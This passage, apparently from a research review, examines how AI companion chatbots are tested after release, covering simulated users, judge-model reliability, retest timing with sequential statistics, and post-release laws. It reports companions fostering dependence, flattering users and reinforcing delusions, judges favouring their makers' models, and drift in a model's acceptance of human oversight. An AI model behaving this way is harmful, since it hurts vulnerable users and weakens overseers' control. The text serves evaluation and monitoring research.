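of seven-turn conversations would fail, and about 84% of those failures would begin after the first reply. Liao and colleagues found 28.14% and 83.58%, and they treat the second figure as evidence that many failures take time to appear. A constant risk explains both numbers just as well. In fact, only 16% of the failures began in the last two turns, compared with the 25% that a constant risk would produce. Easily provoked companions had already failed by then, which could hide some increase, but the study does not show that replies become riskier as a conversation goes on.

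*CompanionSafe* also shows that the failure rate depends heavily on which model plays the user. On a smaller set of situations, with the same companions and judge, the rate was 5.13% when GPT-4o mini played the user and 18.65% when Gemini 3.8 Flash did. The researchers chose Gemini for the main study because it provoked the most failures. That makes sense for finding faults, but it means the 28% failure rate is not an estimate of how often companions fail in ordinary use.

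*CompanionBench* (Liu, Chai and colleagues, 2026) simulates users with a rule drawn from psychological theories of how people come to confide in one another. Each persona has things it will say at once, things it will say only after the companion has earned some trust, and its most private thoughts, which it guards closely. The companion earns access by listening well and loses it by judging, lecturing or rushing. In one example, a woman says she is getting married next year and is terrified. She closes up if the companion cheerfully tells her that this is normal and that the couple will be happy, but tells it more if it recognises her fear of losing control of her life.

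The researchers tested 28 models in English and Chinese, with 500 personas in each language and 20 turns per conversation. The most common failure was offering warmth, such as empty encouragement, instead of real help. Models designed for role-play ranked near the bottom. No model's average reached the guarded core, though the researchers attribute this partly to their own rule and partly to the limits of one session.

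CompanionBench has a better check on its simulator than the other designs. The researchers shuffled the companion's moves within each conversation and found that the user's reactions fitted the real order much better than the shuffled one. The simulated user was therefore responding to the companion, not just opening up at preset points in the conversation. After training on hundreds of thousands of real user messages, the simulator was also much better at predicting messages from users it hadn't seen before.

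Only 2.28% of the real turns contained deep disclosure that a companion had earned, so the researchers had to write synthetic conversations to teach the simulator how people open up to a good companion and withdraw from a bad one. The reactions that matter most to the benchmark therefore come largely from theory. The researchers have not compared the results with human companions or counsellors, and they list the benchmark's validity outside the simulation as untested.

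### Simulated dependence and real conduct

The users in these studies are simulated, so no one actually becomes dependent. When separation anxiety rises from 0.5 to 0.7 in Theater-Stage-Judge, a program has changed a number by following written criteria for how anxiety grows. If those criteria imply that a flattering companion makes a lonely teenager more attached, the simulated teenager will become more attached whether or not real teenagers would, so the simulation cannot test that assumption. Such assumptions can be wrong. For example, people given a sycophantic AI for three weeks did not spend less time with others.

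Supporters of simulation can reply that they are testing the companion's conduct. Replika told a depressed persona, "You don't need anyone else. I'm here for you." This is a bad thing to tell a depressed person, and a developer can fix it without knowing how any particular person would react. Shen and colleagues describe their framework as a way to probe safety and do not claim that its simulated users represent the population.

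This reply is convincing when simulation is used to show that a model can misbehave, because a simulated user only has to reach one plausible conversation history after which the model often misbehaves. It is weaker when simulation is used to estimate the overall rate of misbehaviour, because simulated users must then also produce each kind of history about as often as real people do. Replay takes its histories from real conversations, but a simulator has to invent them. For the student's third month, it has to invent hundreds of messages in a row, and each unrealistic message can steer the conversation somewhere a real student would not have gone.

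A developer can therefore reasonably delay a release if the model gives a simulated student a dangerous reply. A good result after 90 simulated days is much weaker evidence that the model is safe to use for three months, because real students may say things the simulated one never did.

### Checking the model that judges

Testing conduct also requires identifying bad conduct, and in all four studies a language model does most of the labelling. Researchers usually check the model's labels against people's. They often measure agreement with κ (kappa), which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance.

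For Theater-Stage-Judge, three experts scored 100 episodes without seeing GPT-4.1's scores. Agreement was good (κ = 0.79, using a version of κ that gives partial credit for near misses). The sample included episodes at all five score levels by design, so it may have contained more clear successes and failures than usual, which would make agreement easier.

In the Replika study, GPT-5 agreed with human labels on 86.8% of 250 exchanges. If about 15% of the sample was harmful, as in the full set, a judge that called every reply harmless would have agreed with the human labels about 85% of the time. Juneja and Lomidze would need to report how many harmful replies GPT-5 missed, and how many harmless ones it flagged, to show that it can distinguish harmful replies from harmless ones.

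CompanionSafe's judge, Claude Sonnet 5, agreed almost perfectly with human labels overall (κ = 0.95). Agreement was lower on conversations with Gemini 3.8 Flash, one of the safer companions, where κ was 0.79 for Claude Sonnet 5 and 0.11 for GPT-4o, another candidate judge. Gemini's failure rate was 4.65% by the human labels and 6.98% by Claude Sonnet 5's. As companions get safer, a few doubtful cases account for more of the result, so the overall agreement that Liao and colleagues report is weak evidence of how well a judge will work on the next generation of companions.

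Judges can also favour models from their own company. CompanionBench used judges from three companies and found that this raised scores by about 0.2 to 0.3 points on a ten-point scale. Leaving out the same-company judge would make scores harder to compare, because some judges are stricter than others and models from different companies would face different panels. Liu, Chai and colleagues instead estimate each model's quality and each judge's generosity together, similar to the correction for strict and lenient reviewers of the interview agent Zara. This matters because the most and least generous judges differed by 0.95 points, while the top three models' English scores were 8.27, 8.24 and 8.21.

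Theater-Stage-Judge used only one judge, an OpenAI model, and two of its six companions were also OpenAI models. This could partly explain why GPT-5 ranked first in average safety, though the article's results do not show whether it does. A panel of judges would reduce the problem, but even a perfect judge could assess only the conversations that the simulated user produced.

### How closely simulated users resemble people

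The evidence for simulated users is most favourable when developers use them to compare models. *SimulatorArena* (2025) used 909 conversations in which people worked with language models on mathematics tutoring or document writing. When simulators were given a user's background and writing style, their ratings had a rank correlation of 0.7 with human ratings on both tasks. This agreement is useful for an inexpensive test, although the tasks were much more structured than confiding in an AI companion.

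*PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated users with real people more directly. In the experiment, 530 people from 52 countries talked to four models and ranked them. The researchers then gave GPT-4o each person's profile and had it do the same tasks. The simulated users put the four models in the same overall order as the people did, but predicted individual preferences poorly. They picked a person's favourite model 32.3% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing and 68.8% for the person's own ratings. A developer could use such a simulator to choose between models, but not to find out which one suits a particular student.

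Simulated users are also easier for an agent to help than real ones. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people on the customer-service tasks in a popular benchmark, where a language model normally plays the customer. The simulators were too cooperative and tended to give all the necessary information at the start, and the tested agent succeeded more often with them than with people. The best simulator scored 76.0 out of 100 for overall resemblance to human users, while separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another.

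*Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (Liu, Yun and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern using seven simulation methods and 1,000 real conversations on 16 subjects. Real users wrote an average of 150 words per conversation. General-purpose models prompted to act as users wrote between 309 and 2,102, and gave more unprompted detail about personal relationships and plans. UserLM, a model trained to imitate users, wrote only 90.

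A real student might mention a bad week in half a sentence between two questions about homework, whereas a simulated one may explain the whole problem. The companion is then much less likely to miss it. Missed context seems to account for a growing share of the remaining failures in leading models, so a test with talkative simulated users could make a companion look safer than it is.

Simulated users are too friendly, and they also react differently from real users, so evaluators can't correct for the gap by adjusting scores by a constant amount. In *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?*, Huang (2026) took real ChatGPT conversations in which the assistant had challenged or endorsed something the user believed, and compared the user's next message with one that a simulator wrote from the same point.

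| | User disputes a challenge | User disputes an endorsement |
|---|---|---|
| Real users | 20.5% | 8.2% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 27.1% | 27.1% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 33.8% | 25.6% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 43.4% | 23.6% |

Real users objected more often when the assistant disagreed with them. When simulating users, GPT-6 Luna objected equally often whether the assistant agreed or disagreed, because it responded mainly to whether the assistant was right. When the assistant endorsed a belief that a judge model considered false, Luna objected 58.1% of the time, compared with 12.2% for real users. In one case, it corrected a claim about black holes that its simulated user was supposed to believe.

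This fault could hide the gradual effects that long simulations are meant to find. A simulated user that keeps correcting a chatbot would interrupt the kind of spiral into false belief that Chandra and colleagues modelled, and the evaluator might conclude that the chatbot was harmless. Huang's percentages are approximate, since models did all the labelling and the sample contained only clear challenges and endorsements. The Claude figures come from a smaller sample of 200 conversations. But the simulators differed enough that it makes sense to check each one before relying on it.

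*PRISM-X* also found that sycophancy develops differently in conversations with real and simulated users. The researchers scored both sides of each conversation for sycophancy on a ten-point scale. Each extra point from a real user predicted a rise of 0.15 points in the model's next reply, while an extra point from a simulated user predicted a fall of 0.08. The simulated users were also far more flattering from early on, averaging 3.41 against 1.18 for people. A simulation can therefore start with too much flattery and still miss how flattery builds up between a model and a person. These are correlations from short conversations, and Kirk and colleagues used GPT-4o, which is now an old model.

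The simulated users in *PRISM-X* also resembled one another too closely, most of all when they discussed emotional wellbeing, where the real conversations varied most. An evaluator who simulated 1,000 students might in effect be testing a few students many times. The evaluator would be especially likely to miss rare but serious histories, such as Allan Brooks's month with ChatGPT.

Better language models will not necessarily solve these problems. Zhou and colleagues found that, outside OpenAI's GPT series, more capable models were not reliably more realistic users. Capable assistants have learned to be clear, knowledgeable and helpful, and realistic users are often none of these. When Huang showed Luna examples of real users' reactions, it objected less often overall but became no more sensitive to whether the assistant agreed with it. Telling Luna to use only what the user had shown they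 knew, and to react to agreement or disagreement, worked better, but the rate at which it disputed challenges it judged to be wrong barely changed.

All of these comparisons cover single conversations, so they don't show how well a simulator would imitate someone over weeks. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) gives some reason to expect simulators to do worse over that time. The researchers trained assistants with different simulators and then had people try the assistants. They concluded that drift from realistic user behaviour over many turns does the most damage in open-ended tasks such as creative writing. Daily chat with a companion is at least as open-ended, so drift may be as damaging there.

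Researchers could test a long simulation against a human trial that has already finished. In the UK trial, for example, the gap in how engaging people found the warmer and colder models narrowed over the month. A team could give simulated users the same models for the same number of sessions, without giving the simulator the trial's results, and check whether the gap narrows as it did in the trial. If it did, and the simulator also matched a second trial, developers would have a reason to trust its forecasts for a new model. The trials would need to have ended after the simulator's training data was collected, since otherwise the simulator might reproduce results from that data.

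## When to evaluate again: on a schedule, after an event, or continuously

Even an accurate forecast of three months of use would apply only to the version of the system the developer tested, so someone has to decide when to test again. Evaluators can retest at fixed intervals, after a defined event, at times the developer does not know in advance, or continuously.

| Timing | Catches best | Tends to miss | Main cost |
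|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed interval | Changes that nobody reported | Problems that come and go between reviews | Long delays |
| Event-triggered | Effects of a known change | Gradual or unreported change | Agreeing on triggers and reporting them |
| Unannounced | Faults a company might tidy up before a planned review | Problems between visits | Access at short notice |
| Continuous | Sudden changes and rare failures | Anything the chosen signals leave out | Staff, privacy and false alarms |

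### The case for a fixed schedule

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) compares timings for reviews in which independent evaluators work inside an AI company with employee-like access. With a fixed schedule, the company and the evaluators can plan staffing and reuse the same arrangements. Evaluators can also compare results between rounds and check whether the company fixed earlier faults.

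A schedule also does not depend on the developer admitting that anything has changed, an advantage that matters more for outsiders. Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, had a language model play a user with delusional or conspiratorial ideas in 20-turn conversations. In early October 2025, they tested GPT-5 through OpenAI's API, the interface that other software uses to reach a model. They compared the results with a mid-August benchmark that used the same 14 opening prompts.

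In August, GPT-5 showed about ten times as much harmful behaviour (such as reinforcing a delusion) as helpful behaviour (such as pushing back). In October, under the same API model name, it showed more helpful than harmful behaviour by a similar margin. The comparison is small, but a difference in procedure is unlikely to explain the reversal, because GPT-4o's results were about the same in both rounds. The cause may be OpenAI's October 3 update to ChatGPT, which aimed to improve its handling of people in distress. An evaluator who waited for a new model name before testing again would have missed this improvement, and would have missed a decline just as easily.

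Sometimes the developer does not know about the change either. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) mentions infrastructure faults at Anthropic in 2025 that made Claude's replies worse. They went undetected for weeks, even though at their peak they affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4.

### How long a problem can go unnoticed

The main weakness of a schedule is delay. Suppose an evaluator reviews an assistant every 180 days and a problem is equally likely to start on any day. The average wait until the next review is 90 days. If each review finds the problem with probability p, the average delay with an interval of h days is

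h/2 + h(1 − p)/p

because the problem survives (1 − p)/p reviews on average. With an 80% chance of detection, the delay is 135 days. Reviewing every 90 days with a test that finds the problem only half the time gives the same result. If a problem arises only after months of conversation and the test contains no history, p is close to zero and no interval is short enough.

A model may also be released and replaced between reviews. A review 180 days after the launch of Claude Fable 5 would fall on December 6, 2026, when version 5.2 was already in use, so a schedule with no other checks would skip version 5.1.

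Unannounced reviews are harder for a company to prepare for, but they slightly lengthen the average wait between the start of a problem and the next review. If the evaluator picks one random day in each 180-day period instead of reviewing exactly every 180 days, the average wait rises from 90 to 105 days. This happens because two reviews can fall almost a year apart, and a problem is more likely to start during a long gap than a short one.

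Charnock and colleagues point out that unannounced visits to a company's offices are expensive because the company may need to vet visitors, provide secure devices and make staff available at short notice. Testing a chat product from an ordinary account avoids these costs, and anyone can do it without telling the company.

### How much data each check needs

The chance of finding a problem depends heavily on the amount of data. Suppose an assistant encourages unhealthy dependence in 10 of every 100,000 turns, close to the rate OpenAI observed for GPT-5.2. An evaluator wants an 80% chance of detecting a doubling to 20, and accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm if nothing has changed. The number of turns needed is approximately

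n = [(1.645√p₀ + 0.842√p₁) / (p₁ − p₀)]² ≈ 80,000

where p₀ is the old rate, p₁ is the new one, and the two constants correspond to the 5% and the 80%. In 80,000 turns, the evaluator should expect 8 flagged replies if nothing has changed and 16 if the rate has doubled.

A large developer can collect this much data almost immediately. If each of ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users in April 2025 had sent one message a week, the product would have produced 80,000 replies in under two minutes. An outside group that sent 4,000 prompts resembling ordinary use, the number the Youth AI Safety Institute sent, would expect 0.4 flagged replies before the doubling and 0.8 after, which is far too few to tell the two rates apart. Outsiders can get more from a small sample by choosing prompts that often provoke the fault, but they then learn little about how common it is in ordinary use.

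The figure of 80,000 also assumes the evaluator already knows the old rate. If the evaluator must estimate that rate from an earlier sample of the same size, each sample needs about 185,000 turns.

Another assumption is that turns are independent. Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, argues that this is hard to justify for deployed systems because users adapt their prompts to earlier replies. Turns from the same user therefore tend to resemble one another. With 20 turns from each user and a correlation of 0.05 between them, the evaluator needs 1 + 19 × 0.05 = 1.95 times as much data as if the turns were independent.

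A small repeated test that finds no change may have been unable to detect one. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) recommends testing the same model against itself to measure the noise, then stating how large a change the test could have missed. Kaplan also warns against relying on an overall score. In a preliminary experiment covering seven kinds of behaviour, the overall score did not change, although the model's self-interest and acceptance of human oversight had shifted.

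### Checking often without constant false alarms

A developer with plenty of data may want to check every month or even every hour, but more frequent checks produce more false alarms. If each check has a 5% chance of a false alarm, 12 independent checks have a 1 − 0.95¹² ≈ 46% chance of producing at least one. The chance is lower if the checks share data. Daily checks would produce about 18 false alarms a year. Dividing the 5% equally among 12 checks keeps the chance of any false alarm to at most 5%, but each check then needs about 147,000 turns instead of 80,000.

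Sequential tests handle repeated checks more efficiently. According to *WATCH* (2025), a paper on monitoring deployed AI systems, they date back at least to the statistician Abraham Wald's 1945 work. Some newer versions let the evaluator look at the data at any time and stop once the evidence is strong enough.

Richter, He and colleagues (2024), in *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, use one of these newer tests and explain it in terms of betting. A gambler starts with one dollar and repeatedly bets that the model has changed. A good strategy will make the money grow if the model has changed. Otherwise, the bets are fair at best, so no strategy can be expected to make money.

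The evaluator raises an alarm when the gambler has $20. If the model has not changed, the probability of ever reaching $20 is at most 1 in 20, however often the evaluator checks. This follows from a theorem called Ville's inequality. The 5% limit on false alarms therefore applies to the whole series of checks instead of each one.

To detect the doubling in the example above, the gambler's money doubles with every flagged reply and shrinks by about 0.01% with every other reply. After n turns with k flagged replies, the gambler has approximately

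W = 2ᵏ × e^(−n/10,000)

dollars. If 80,000 turns contain 8 flagged replies, as expected when nothing has changed, the gambler is left with 9 cents. If they contain 16, the gambler has about $22 and the evaluator raises the alarm.

If the rate doubles, this test raises an alarm after about 85,000 turns on average, which is roughly as much data as a single conventional check needs. Its advantage is greater for larger increases. If the rate rises fivefold, the alarm comes after fewer than 15,000 turns on average.

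The test also makes it practical to track many problems at once. A developer who monitors 20 kinds of misbehaviour in five groups of users is running 100 tests, and could keep the overall chance of a false alarm at 5% by raising the alarm threshold from $20 to $2,000. Detecting a doubling would then take an average of about 205,000 turns per group, about 2.4 times as many as with the $20 threshold.

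A long quiet period can delay detection. A gambler who is down to 9 cents when a problem starts needs about 150,000 turns to reach $20. The evaluator can give the gambler a fresh dollar from time to time, but the 5% guarantee then no longer covers the whole period. Evaluators can instead set an acceptable rate of false alarms, such as one a year. Xie describes the general trade-off between limiting false alarms and detecting problems quickly. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) measures this trade-off within conversations, using the share of safe conversations that a monitor wrongly flags and how far an unsafe one gets before the alarm.

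### Tests on live models

Richter and colleagues tested their method on three small open-weight models. They made ten corrupted versions of each model by using further training to remove its safety training, then tested whether the toxicity of the replies had changed. For the corrupted versions of Llama 3 that were closest to the original, the test detected the change almost 80% of the time within 2,000 samples. When the model had not changed, false alarms stayed below 5%. Evaluators can also set a tolerance so that small, harmless differences do not trigger an alarm. The experiment measured broad changes in toxicity, so it does not show that a few thousand samples are enough to detect changes in rare failures.

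Researchers have also used sequential testing on commercial services. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes the Stability Monitor, which typically sends a service 800 short requests every few hours and compares the replies with a baseline. In controlled trials, the monitor detected most changes, such as a switch to a different model, at the next check. One small change to the randomness of the replies took 18 checks to detect.

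Leshin and colleagues then monitored several companies that offered the same open-weight model, Kimi K2. They detected no changes in the service run by Moonshot, which created the model. But in November 2025, nearly every check of DeepInfra's service raised an alarm. If every alarm had led to a full safety evaluation, evaluators would have had to start one every few hours.

Continuous checks can be cheap. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025), researchers sent the letter "x" to 189 live services every hour for more than four months and recorded the probabilities of the possible next words. They identified 37 likely changes. At GPT-4.1's prices, the method costs about $0.14 a year per service, compared with $332 for repeating a 100-question benchmark every hour. Only 23% of the services they could reach through one large gateway return these probabilities,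 but a newer method by Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues works without them.

These cheap checks show that a model has changed but not whether it has become more harmful. They are also static, so they would miss a student's growing dependence on an assistant. A service's API may also behave differently from the product people use. Kirgis and colleagues found nearly twice as much harmful behaviour from GPT-4o through the API as in ChatGPT.

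### Choosing triggers

An event-triggered evaluation depends on someone deciding in advance which events matter.

| Trigger | Where the evaluator would see it | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| A new model, memory feature or system prompt | The developer's change log | Nobody records or reports the change |
| A new group of users | Sign-ups by age, country or language | The product spreads to a group that the records do not identify |
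| An incident | User reports, news or internal warnings | Someone has already come to harm |
| Longer or more personal use | Conversation lengths and subjects | The rise is too gradual to cross the threshold |

A good way to choose triggers for re-evaluation is to start from the evidence that the system is safe. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose in *Frontier AI Auditing* that each safety certification list the conditions it depends on, such as the model version and safety settings. A material change in these conditions would suspend or downgrade the certification until auditors had reviewed it.

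For evidence about long-term use, the conditions should also cover who the users are and how much they use the model. In the UK trial, for example, adults had short weekday conversations with a model. The trial would be weak evidence about teenagers, or about adults who talk to the model for an hour a day, so a developer relying on it should evaluate again if either group grows.

The threshold also needs a sensible baseline. Suppose a developer plans a review whenever the average conversation is at least 10% longer than in the previous month. If conversations grow by 3% a month, they will be 43% longer after a year without triggering a review. If the developer instead compares each month with the last full evaluation, the same growth will trigger a review in the fourth month. This adjustment is easy to make, but it works only for changes that the developer measures.

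Length of use can also trigger an evaluation. The developer could evaluate again when the first large group of users reaches 90 days of use. If a new version arrives sooner, as it did with Claude Fable 5, the evaluation would have to follow users through the upgrade.

Events inside a company are harder for outsiders to use as triggers. Charnock and colleagues note that evaluators often depend on the developer to tell them about an event, and the two sides may disagree about whether it justifies a review. Brundage and colleagues write that there is no consensus on how large a change must be before a system needs a new certification. Until there is one, the developer has considerable freedom to decide that a change is too minor to report.

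Operators often save money by shortening the time a model spends reasoning before it answers, which might seem a minor change. Kaplan trained versions of a small open-weight model on medical advice, with a different share of subtly harmful advice in each. When the models reasoned before answering, those trained on up to 75% harmful advice behaved like one trained only on correct advice. With reasoning switched off, behaviour worsened steadily as the share of harmful advice grew. This is why a change in reasoning settings should prompt a new test, although Kaplan corrupted the models deliberately and the experiment does not show that commercial models have such hidden faults.

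Even with complete records of updates, an evaluator may not know when to test again. Zhang and Esposito compared the performance of the interview agent Zara with its developers' change log. Most of the change in its overall score occurred between the recorded updates to the live product. The largest jump, 0.34 standard deviations after adjusting for the reviewers, came seven weeks after the most recent update. The cause could have been an unrecorded configuration change, an unannounced update by the underlying model's supplier, or a change in the applicants. An evaluator who tested Zara only after recorded updates would have missed the jump when it happened.

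A trigger also can't make up for a poor test. OpenAI tested its sycophantic GPT-4o update at the right time, but not for sycophancy.

### How often is often enough?

Zhang and Esposito offer a simple formula for the best interval. A firm that evaluates every h weeks pays for the evaluations, but it also loses money by acting on outdated information in between. If sampling noise is small, the weekly cost that depends on the interval is approximately

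c/h + κqh/2

where c is the cost of one evaluation, q is how quickly the system's performance drifts (the variance it adds each week), and κ is how much uncertainty about performance costs the firm. The cost is lowest when

h = √(2c/κq).

The best interval therefore halves if the system drifts four times as fast or an evaluation costs a quarter as much. Continuous evaluation is ideal only in the limit where evaluations cost nothing or the system drifts infinitely fast.

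Zhang and Esposito could not calculate the best interval between evaluations for Zara because they did not know the costs, but they did estimate how long the evidence stays useful. After about five weeks without an evaluation or an update, the uncertainty about Zara's performance would be as large as the biggest change they had seen around an update. The estimate is very imprecise, with a range of 1 to 21 weeks, and Zara's performance moved in a few jumps instead of drifting smoothly. Even 21 weeks (147 days) is shorter than the 180 days in the earlier example.

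More frequent evaluations are useful only if the developer can act on them. Zara's reviewers scored a new batch of interviews about every two weeks, but the firm updated the live product only three times in five months. Weekly reviews might have produced more findings without leading to more fixes.

### Combining the timings

Different parts of a system change at different speeds, so one interval is unlikely to suit them all. Brundage and colleagues propose to match the frequency of review to the speed of change:

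- Auditors would examine slow-changing matters, such as a company's safety culture and how it responds to incidents, once or twice a year.
- Releases, major training runs and incidents would trigger their own reviews.
- Automated systems would continuously monitor the fastest-changing matters, including model behaviour, configuration and how people use the product.

This is a sensible division of effort, but it doesn't work well for gradual effects on users. Researchers have to ask people whether they have become lonelier, and a survey every few months would suit a change that develops over months. Evaluators also need frequent measurements to learn how fast something changes. Even with 14 batches of interviews, Zhang and Esposito could only roughly estimate Zara's rate of drift. A cautious developer would therefore start with frequent evaluations and space them out only if the results proved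 stable.

Charnock and colleagues prefer to have evaluators continuously present inside the company, with targeted investigations after serious incidents or major changes. The evaluators would not have to negotiate access each time, and they could check whether fixes last. Other industries have precedents for this. The US nuclear regulator, for example, stations at least two inspectors at each power plant.

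Permanent evaluators are expensive, and they may become too close to the company. Charnock et al. suggest that the evaluators' colleagues who work elsewhere could periodically review their findings. Where a continuous presence is not yet feasible, they recommend regular reviews, with extra ones after important events. The length of each review would depend on what the evaluators find. One investigation at OpenAI took six days instead of the planned two. The proposal concerns the risks of AI that companies use internally, so it does not directly address how often to study ordinary users.

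For the student's AI companion, a developer could combine scheduled, event-triggered and continuous evaluation at a reasonable cost. An hourly check with fixed prompts would detect unannounced changes to the model. Sequential tests would track flagged replies separately for new and long-term users. A fuller evaluation, including long conversations and stored memories, would follow an alarm from either system or any change to the model, its memory or its reasoning settings.

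The developer would also survey the same users about loneliness and reliance every three months. These surveys could detect the student's growing dependence even if it never produced a flagged reply or coincided with an update.

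## What laws and company frameworks require after release

The main AI laws do not require developers to survey users about loneliness and reliance every three months. By late 2026, the EU, China and several US states had adopted rules on what AI companies must do after release. The rules for the most powerful models mostly concern catastrophes, while those for companion products concern self-harm, children and, in China, dependence.

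| Rule | Who it covers | What the company must assess or report | When | Where long use comes in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 72 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Performance and compliance | Throughout the system's life | Not mentioned |
| EU Code of Practice | Signatories whose general-purpose models pose systemic risk | Systemic risks | At release and after a material change | Not part of the trigger |
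| California SB 53 and New York RAISE Act | Large developers of frontier models | Catastrophic risks | Yearly framework review, quarterly summaries of internal use | Not mentioned |
| Illinois SB 315 | Large developers of frontier models | Catastrophic risks, plus an independent audit | At each major release, and yearly from 2028 | Not mentioned |
| California SB 243 | Operators of companion chatbots | Crisis referrals and suicide protocols | Yearly from July 2027 | Break reminders for minors |
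| China's Interim Measures | Public services that offer continuing emotional interaction | Safeguards, crisis handling, user numbers, ages and usage time | At launch, after major changes and at set user numbers | Usage time and signs of dependence |

### The EU's monitoring duty

Article 72 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to monitor them after release. Providers must follow a written plan to collect and analyse data on each system's performance throughout its lifetime, and use the data to check that the system still meets the Act's requirements. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives the current text of the article.

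Article 72 has applied since August 2, 2026, but it obliges providers to check compliance with requirements that do not yet apply. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"* lists the article as in force from that date for AI in regulated products such as toys and medical devices. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law of July 2026, postponed the sections that define high-risk systems and set their requirements until December 2, 2027 for a list of sensitive uses, and until August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products.

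Under Article 111, with some exceptions, the Act will cover a high-risk system released before the postponed dates only if its design changes significantly afterwards. This makes Article 72 even less likely to have much practical effect before December 2027. The European Parliament says the postponement is meant to ensure that the necessary standards are ready first.

The delay makes little difference to the student with the AI companion, because companionship is not on the list of high-risk uses. The list includes school admissions, grading and recruitment, so an interview agent like Zara would be covered if its maker sold it in Europe. The list also includes emotion recognition, which the Act defines as inferring emotions from biometric data. That definition excludes a companion that infers sadness from typed messages, but it might include one designed to infer sadness from the user's voice.

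A general assistant is usually not classified as high-risk. Classification depends on the intended purpose the provider specifies, so an assistant does not become high-risk just because a manager asks it about job applicants. Authorities can still investigate a general-purpose system that businesses can use directly for a high-risk purpose.

The European Commission must consider every year whether to change the list, so it could propose adding AI companions. Even then, Article 72 might not cover users' dependence on them. The Act defines performance as a system's ability to achieve its intended purpose, and a companion intended to keep people company could do that well while its users withdrew from their friends. Article 72 would cover dependence only where it affected compliance with the Act's other requirements.

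### Reassessment under the EU Code of Practice

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. A Code of Practice published in July 2025 sets out how companies that sign it can meet these rules. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) reports that a signatory must reassess a model with systemic risk when its capabilities change materially. The company judges whether a change is material to its safety justification.

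This is an event-triggered evaluation, and the event is a change in the model. A student's growing dependence on an unchanged model does not alter the model's capabilities, so it would not prompt a new assessment under this trigger. Memory features are a harder case because they can change a model's replies without changing its weights. Under the Code, the company would decide whether an update like ChatGPT's April 2025 memory upgrade was material.

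Kwon and Casper focus mainly on models that companies use internally, which can change continuously without a release date. Their criticism also applies to products with memory, because a user's stored history can grow every day without anyone recording it as an update.

### Frontier laws in three US states

California, New York and Illinois have passed similar laws on frontier models, the most powerful general-purpose AI models. The Illinois law, signed on July 6, 2026, goes furthest. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). A small company that only connects its companion app to another firm's model is not covered.

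From 2028, a large developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and review it at least once a year. It must also publish a report with each new or substantially modified model. Developers have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California.

The definition of catastrophic risk excludes gradual harm because it requires a single incident to cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The model must also have given expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded control.

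Suppose an assistant's flattery made 1,000 users seriously ill over a year, 20 times the law's threshold for injuries. The law would not cover the case, however many users fell ill, because the illnesses would not come from a single incident and flattery is not one of the kinds of conduct the law lists.

Of the three states, only Illinois requires independent audits, which large developers must commission every year from 2028. New York's legislature had passed a similar requirement, but *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, reports that it was dropped during negotiations heavily influenced by the industry. Illinois's auditors will assess a developer's internal controls and check whether it has complied with the law, which includes following its own framework.

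This kind of audit can expose a company that breaks its promises, but it is less useful when the promises leave out something important. An auditor who checked only whether OpenAI had followed its launch process in April 2025 would not have reported a missing sycophancy test, because the process did not require one.

The law also lets developers decide when a model has changed enough to need a new report. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires each developer to explain in its framework how it makes that decision, though the version cited here is earlier than the one the governor signed. Publishing the criterion at least lets outsiders check whether a company follows it. Kwon and Casper criticise California's and New York's laws for not defining which changes require updated disclosures.

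The earlier bill also accepts a system card as the required report. Anthropic and OpenAI already publish system cards, so the requirement mostly makes their existing practice compulsory. Penalties reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For a company just above the revenue threshold, that is 0.2% and 0.6% of annual revenue.

### California's rules for companion chatbots

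California regulates companion chatbots separately, under SB 243. These are AI systems designed to provide adaptive, human-like social interactions. According to Skadden's *New California ‘Companion Chatbot’ Law* (2025), SB 243 applies to any operator that offers them to users in the state. It therefore covers the student's companion, regardless of its maker's size.

Operators must have protocols for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts. From July 2027, they must also report every year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention. According to the law firm ZwillGen, each report must include the number of times the operator referred users to crisis services in the previous year and describe its protocols on suicidal thoughts and related content.

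A count of referrals is hard to interpret without knowing how many people needed one. Suppose a companion receives 100,000 messages a year that call for a crisis resource, and the share of its replies that name a hotline falls from 33% to 23%, as ChatGPT's did in the Youth AI Safety Institute's tests. The state would see referrals fall by 30%, from 33,000 to 23,000, which could equally mean that fewer users were in distress.

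Operators must use evidence-based methods to measure suicidal thoughts, but the Daily Journal notes that the law gives no guidance on which methods are suitable. Two companies could use very different methods and publish figures that aren't comparable.

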